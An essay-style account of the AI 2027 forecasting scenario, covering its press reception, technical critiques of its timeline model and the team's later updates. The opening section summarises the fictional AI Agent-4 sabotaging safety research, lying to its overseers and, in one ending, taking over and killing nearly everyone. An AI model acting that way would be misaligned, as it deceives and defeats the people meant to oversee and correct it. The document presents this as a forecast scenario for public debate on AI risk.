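In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain narrowly catches its AI model Agent-4 misbehaving. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, some copies get better at safety research, as if the noise had interrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each clue could have an innocent explanation. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times, much as Kokotajlo took his concerns to the newspaper in 2024.

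### One vote, two endings

The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the story splits into two endings, depending on which side wins.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to officials by the end of 2027 and directs the construction of a robot economy in 2028. The American and Chinese AIs then agree to a peace treaty that serves only themselves. In mid-2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone.

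In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4 and questions them separately. They contradict one another, which proves they have been lying. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President gives OpenBrain the computing power of its main rivals. The company gradually fixes the goals of its models and has an obedient superintelligence by April 2028.

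That ending is still uncomfortable. China's AI secretly betrays China, and by 2030 most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control. Ten to twenty executives and officials command the AIs. The team left open whether this group would ever give up its power.

### What the press made of it

Kevin Roose profiled the group that week in a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He described Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher who had written detailed internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold, and had left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Kokotajlo told him that AI agents would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

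Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon and thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing. He doubted that AIs with superhuman coding skills would automatically pick up the other skills they needed for general intelligence, or that progress would be so smooth. He also warned that a dramatic story could leave out duller outcomes in which AI mostly behaves well. He quoted an outside critic, Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said the forecast "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence".

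When Frazier read him that criticism on the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo asked whether Farhadi could point to "anything else that's remotely as good". That was a weak reply, since the best available scenario could still be badly grounded. He had given a better one earlier, when he cited new tests that give AIs long engineering tasks and said the trend suggested they would reliably complete eight-hour tasks within a year or two. He also argued that writing a scenario exposes contradictions in vague beliefs. Some people in his workshops had listed the advances they expected soon, followed by a 15-year gap before superintelligence, and then realised they could not justify the gap. Frazier was friendly and compared him to the election forecaster Nate Silver.

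Alexander joined Kokotajlo for an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and compared his own role to that of a Hollywood actor appearing beside an expert on famine. According to Alexander, Patel repeatedly asked about bottlenecks that might slow progress, and Kokotajlo answered that his model already included them and that progress would be even faster without them. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story of OpenAI's exit agreement, also wrote about the scenario for Vox, under a headline with the question "How realistic is it?"

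In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) greeted Kokotajlo by that title and asked how he coped with his beliefs. Kokotajlo said that he sometimes had nightmares, but that he might be wrong. He now guessed "more like 2028 instead of 2027", and reminded Douthat that the scenario was not a recommendation.

Much of Kokotajlo's conversation with Douthat was about jobs. In the past, workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to new kinds of work. Kokotajlo argued that this would fail with AGI, because AGI could do the new jobs too. Douthat accepted that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber, but said it would still need land, permits and supply chains. He expected mass production to take five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go much faster, because fear of China would push governments to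 create special zones without the usual rules. His prediction depends as much on politics as on technology, and his 2021 forecast was weaker on politics.

Kokotajlo told Frazier that the team had designed the wargames only to get ideas for the story, but that they had proved so popular that the group might make them its main product. In June, Fortune published an article about them, with a headline that called Kokotajlo a "former OpenAI researcher" who thought it was time to start gaming out AI's future.

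In September he recorded a long interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. There he put more weight on the concentration of power. He argued that if a few companies each run a million copies of one to three models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything, and that nobody yet knows how to choose their values. The summary, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, reports his view that AGI could arrive by 2029. In November the team added a note to the AI 2027 website to say that 2027 had been only their single most likely year.

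### Readers and the Vice President

The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that "something like a million people" had visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and that video versions had millions of views. Many visitors to a long document do not finish it. Lifland had forecast the reception before publication, and told Frazier that Twitter views were at about the 70th to 75th percentile of his expectations.

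Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027 when he was a guest on Douthat's podcast later in May. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", he told Douthat, though he had not listened to the interview with Kokotajlo. 80,000 Hours used a clip of the remark in its video about the scenario. Douthat also asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know. The exchange is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but it does not show that the scenario changed any policy.

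### Why journalists trusted him

Interviewers repeatedly cited Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, his time at OpenAI and the equity he had been willing to lose. The AI 2027 website encouraged this by linking his name to the TIME list, Roose's 2024 article and Spicer's review of his old predictions. The 80,000 Hours video called him "very early and very right" about AI.

The equity story became less accurate as interviewers repeated it. Rodriguez said that refusing to sign had meant "giving up millions of dollars in equity", although OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it would not cancel anyone's vested units. The Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance* (2025) says more carefully that he "risked" millions, but dates his departure to 2023, a year too early.

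His willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. His time at OpenAI is better evidence on that point because he saw how a leading AI company worked, but he left a year before AI 2027 was published and could not share confidential information. Only the 2021 forecast tested his judgement directly, and it ended before the feedback loop that AI 2027 depends on.

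## Criticism of the forecast and its record so far

### What "2027" meant

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. He considered 2027 the single most likely year (his mode), but his median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, was 2028.

The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, and 45% later, spread thinly over many years. The mode is 2027, but the chances add up to only 35% by the end of 2027 and 55% by the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2028. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 and still think AGI is 65% likely to arrive later.

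Alexander explained some of this on Astral Codex Ten at publication. He wrote that the others on the team, himself included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". But many readers never saw that post, and the website had no note about it until November 2025.

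### titotal and the timeline model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), titotal examined the supplement that estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

One of the supplement's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. METR had found that time horizons were doubling at a roughly steady rate. The team gave about 40–45% weight to something faster, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the doublings take:

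4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

That is the total for infinitely many doublings, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even before accounting for AI speeding up research. The total does not depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median arrival date of 2035 for a superhuman coder.

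In December 2025, the team argued in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer starting doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. They also defended the infinite horizon. METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its horizon. A curve that reaches infinity by any finite date must become vertical. They thought they should have given this kind of growth more weight, though they admitted that their thinking had been underdeveloped when they published.

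This argument is reasonable about where the curve ends up, but it gives little indication of how soon the curve will bend. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI research had gone at about 0.6 times its speed without AI help, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug. The model started with AI speeding up research 1.1 times and ended with a speedup of 8.5 times. The code took the halfway point as the geometric mean of those numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which gives about 1.9. Fixing this one bug moved the median for a superhuman coder nine months later.

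Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted further fixes, and the team made a few of its own. Together, all the corrections moved that method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

The team preferred its other method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The supplement fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code never used the curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead. The team defended using judgement to adjust a trend, but agreed that the RE-Bench part added little and dropped it from the next model.

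Kokotajlo and Alexander had plotted new AI models on a graph on the AI 2027 website and pointed out that they fitted its curve. titotal showed that the curve did not come from the timeline model, and Lifland confirmed this. The team later found that they had also drawn the curve wrongly. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to be 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. They apologised, but noted that the wrong curve rose faster in 2025 than their model's central path. The new results would have looked even better for them against the central path.

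titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland answered that some decisions depend on AGI dates whether or not anyone estimates them. Someone who starts law school without considering AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. That is a good reason to make a forecast, but not a reason to trust this one. titotal's critique left 2027 possible, but it showed that the model gave the date much less independent support than its graphs suggested. Most of the support came from the forecasters' judgement.

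### Stacked assumptions and slow adoption

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objected that AI 2027 depends on many uncertain assumptions all holding. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

Lifland accepted this objection for the scenario's details. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he said the team chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. For example, he recalled giving only about 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs acquire in the story. A wrong guess about those goals would not matter much, because many others would lead to a similar conflict. The objection is stronger against the few steps that everything else depends on, especially the claims that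 automating coding leads quickly to automating research and that research then accelerates enormously.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. The AI Futures Project published a reply by Alexander, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in July 2025. In November, the two sides described their points of agreement in Asterisk Magazine.

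They can agree on much because AI 2027 does not depend on AI being adopted quickly everywhere. Its feedback loop runs inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the robot economy that the scenario places in 2028, but it would affect the loop mainly by leaving the companies less money for chips.

AI revenue has grown quickly. When the blogger behind Second Thoughts noted in 2026 that businesses find AI hard to integrate, Lifland replied that such anecdotes should carry little weight compared with revenue growth. The blogger answered that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, then around $60 billion a year, was very high for such a new technology but very low for systems as capable as their test scores implied. Both points seem right, and the gap between test scores and revenue is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

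### How Kokotajlo's dates moved

The table gives Kokotajlo's medians for three different milestones, so only dates in the same column are comparable. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

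| Date of forecast | AGI | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | – |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | – |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | – | November 2027 | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 2027 |

The forecasts from August 2026 on assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

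By January 2026 his median forecast for AGI had moved more than two years later. The Guardian reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project team objected that some of the articles implied it had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old forecast's mode with a figure from the new model based on median settings, which made the change look bigger than it was. They also attributed that figure to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was using Lifland's settings, which gave later dates.

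These were mistakes, but the team admitted that it had not made its old medians or new modes easy to find. The headlines were also right that Kokotajlo's median was moving later. It had been doing so for a year, after moving earlier from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reversed direction again, moving Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

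By August the team had a second way to estimate the date, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, to reach 19, which gives May 2028. After weighing other methods, he settled on November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030.

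### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the speed of real progress with the speed in AI 2027 for each measurable prediction (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Overall, progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

The results varied a lot:

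- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. In AI 2027 the leading company got there in June.
- METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn curve.

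The 65% figure gives a rough new date for takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which AI 2027 places within 2027. AI 2027 was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. At 65% of the forecast pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months (21 ÷ 0.65 and 33 ÷ 0.65), so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment the range at 65% was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

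The calculation assumes that real progress will stay slower than the scenario's by the same proportion. But 2025 comes before the scenario's feedback loop starts, so a critic who expects ordinary progress and no intelligence explosion could have predicted that year just as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were also grading their own predictions, although they do not seem to have been generous. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly kept pace with the forecast, and a plain average of all 15 would have given 75%. They averaged by category instead, which gave the lower figure. The AI Futures Project also recorded that the forecast was clearly wrong about the race between companies. AI 2027 put the leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap between the top American companies was at most about two months.

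Second Thoughts raised a more important problem with the average. How much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the core of AI 2027, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, the starting point. He said the help had grown at about the rate the team expected. This explanation is fair, but it means the forecast's central number, which nobody can observe directly, was wrong when the team published it.

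The closest thing to an outside check on the forecast is a survey that the research group Epoch AI scored with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. It covered 421 other forecasters rather than AI 2027 itself. Many of them also expected powerful AI soon, and they made errors similar to AI 2027's. Their median forecast for SWE-bench at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual result was 80.9%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. AI 2027's miss on SWE-bench was therefore common, and its revenue forecast was better than most.

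### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the team announced that it now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team changed its forecast mainly because of a study of Anthropic that METR had published five days before the announcement.

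A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That matches 80% of a doubling if speedups multiply, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.

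Lifland and colleagues wrote that this put the world five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's published multipliers suggest a smaller lead, because they already put overall progress at twice the ordinary pace in January 2027. Either way, the measure that had scored worst in February was now ahead of schedule.

A speedup that large was also unlikely under the team's own model, which gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The team tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. They said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors.

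The evidence is thin for such a large change. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The data covers only one company, and much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

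Still, others outside Kokotajlo's team also took it seriously. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic itself had said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, but also gave a section to the many sceptics.

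Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on a podcast by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. If each improvement makes the next one easy enough, years of progress could fit into months, but if the gains run out early, automating research would bring only a modest speedup. Erdil gave the faster outcome a 10–20% chance within three years and thought the evidence too weak for a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

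That gap is smaller than it sounds, and both men agreed that even Erdil's figure calls for a serious plan. Kokotajlo was also less certain than Patel suggested when he introduced him as expecting superintelligence in 2027. He told Patel that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he was unsure of this too.

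### From forecasting to advocacy

In 2026 Kokotajlo spoke more openly about what governments and companies should do. He had always said that AI 2027 was not a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project titled its July publication *AI 2040: Plan A*. He testified to the US Senate in September. In the November update, he and his colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and pointed readers to AI 2040 for what that agreement could look like. They argued that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.
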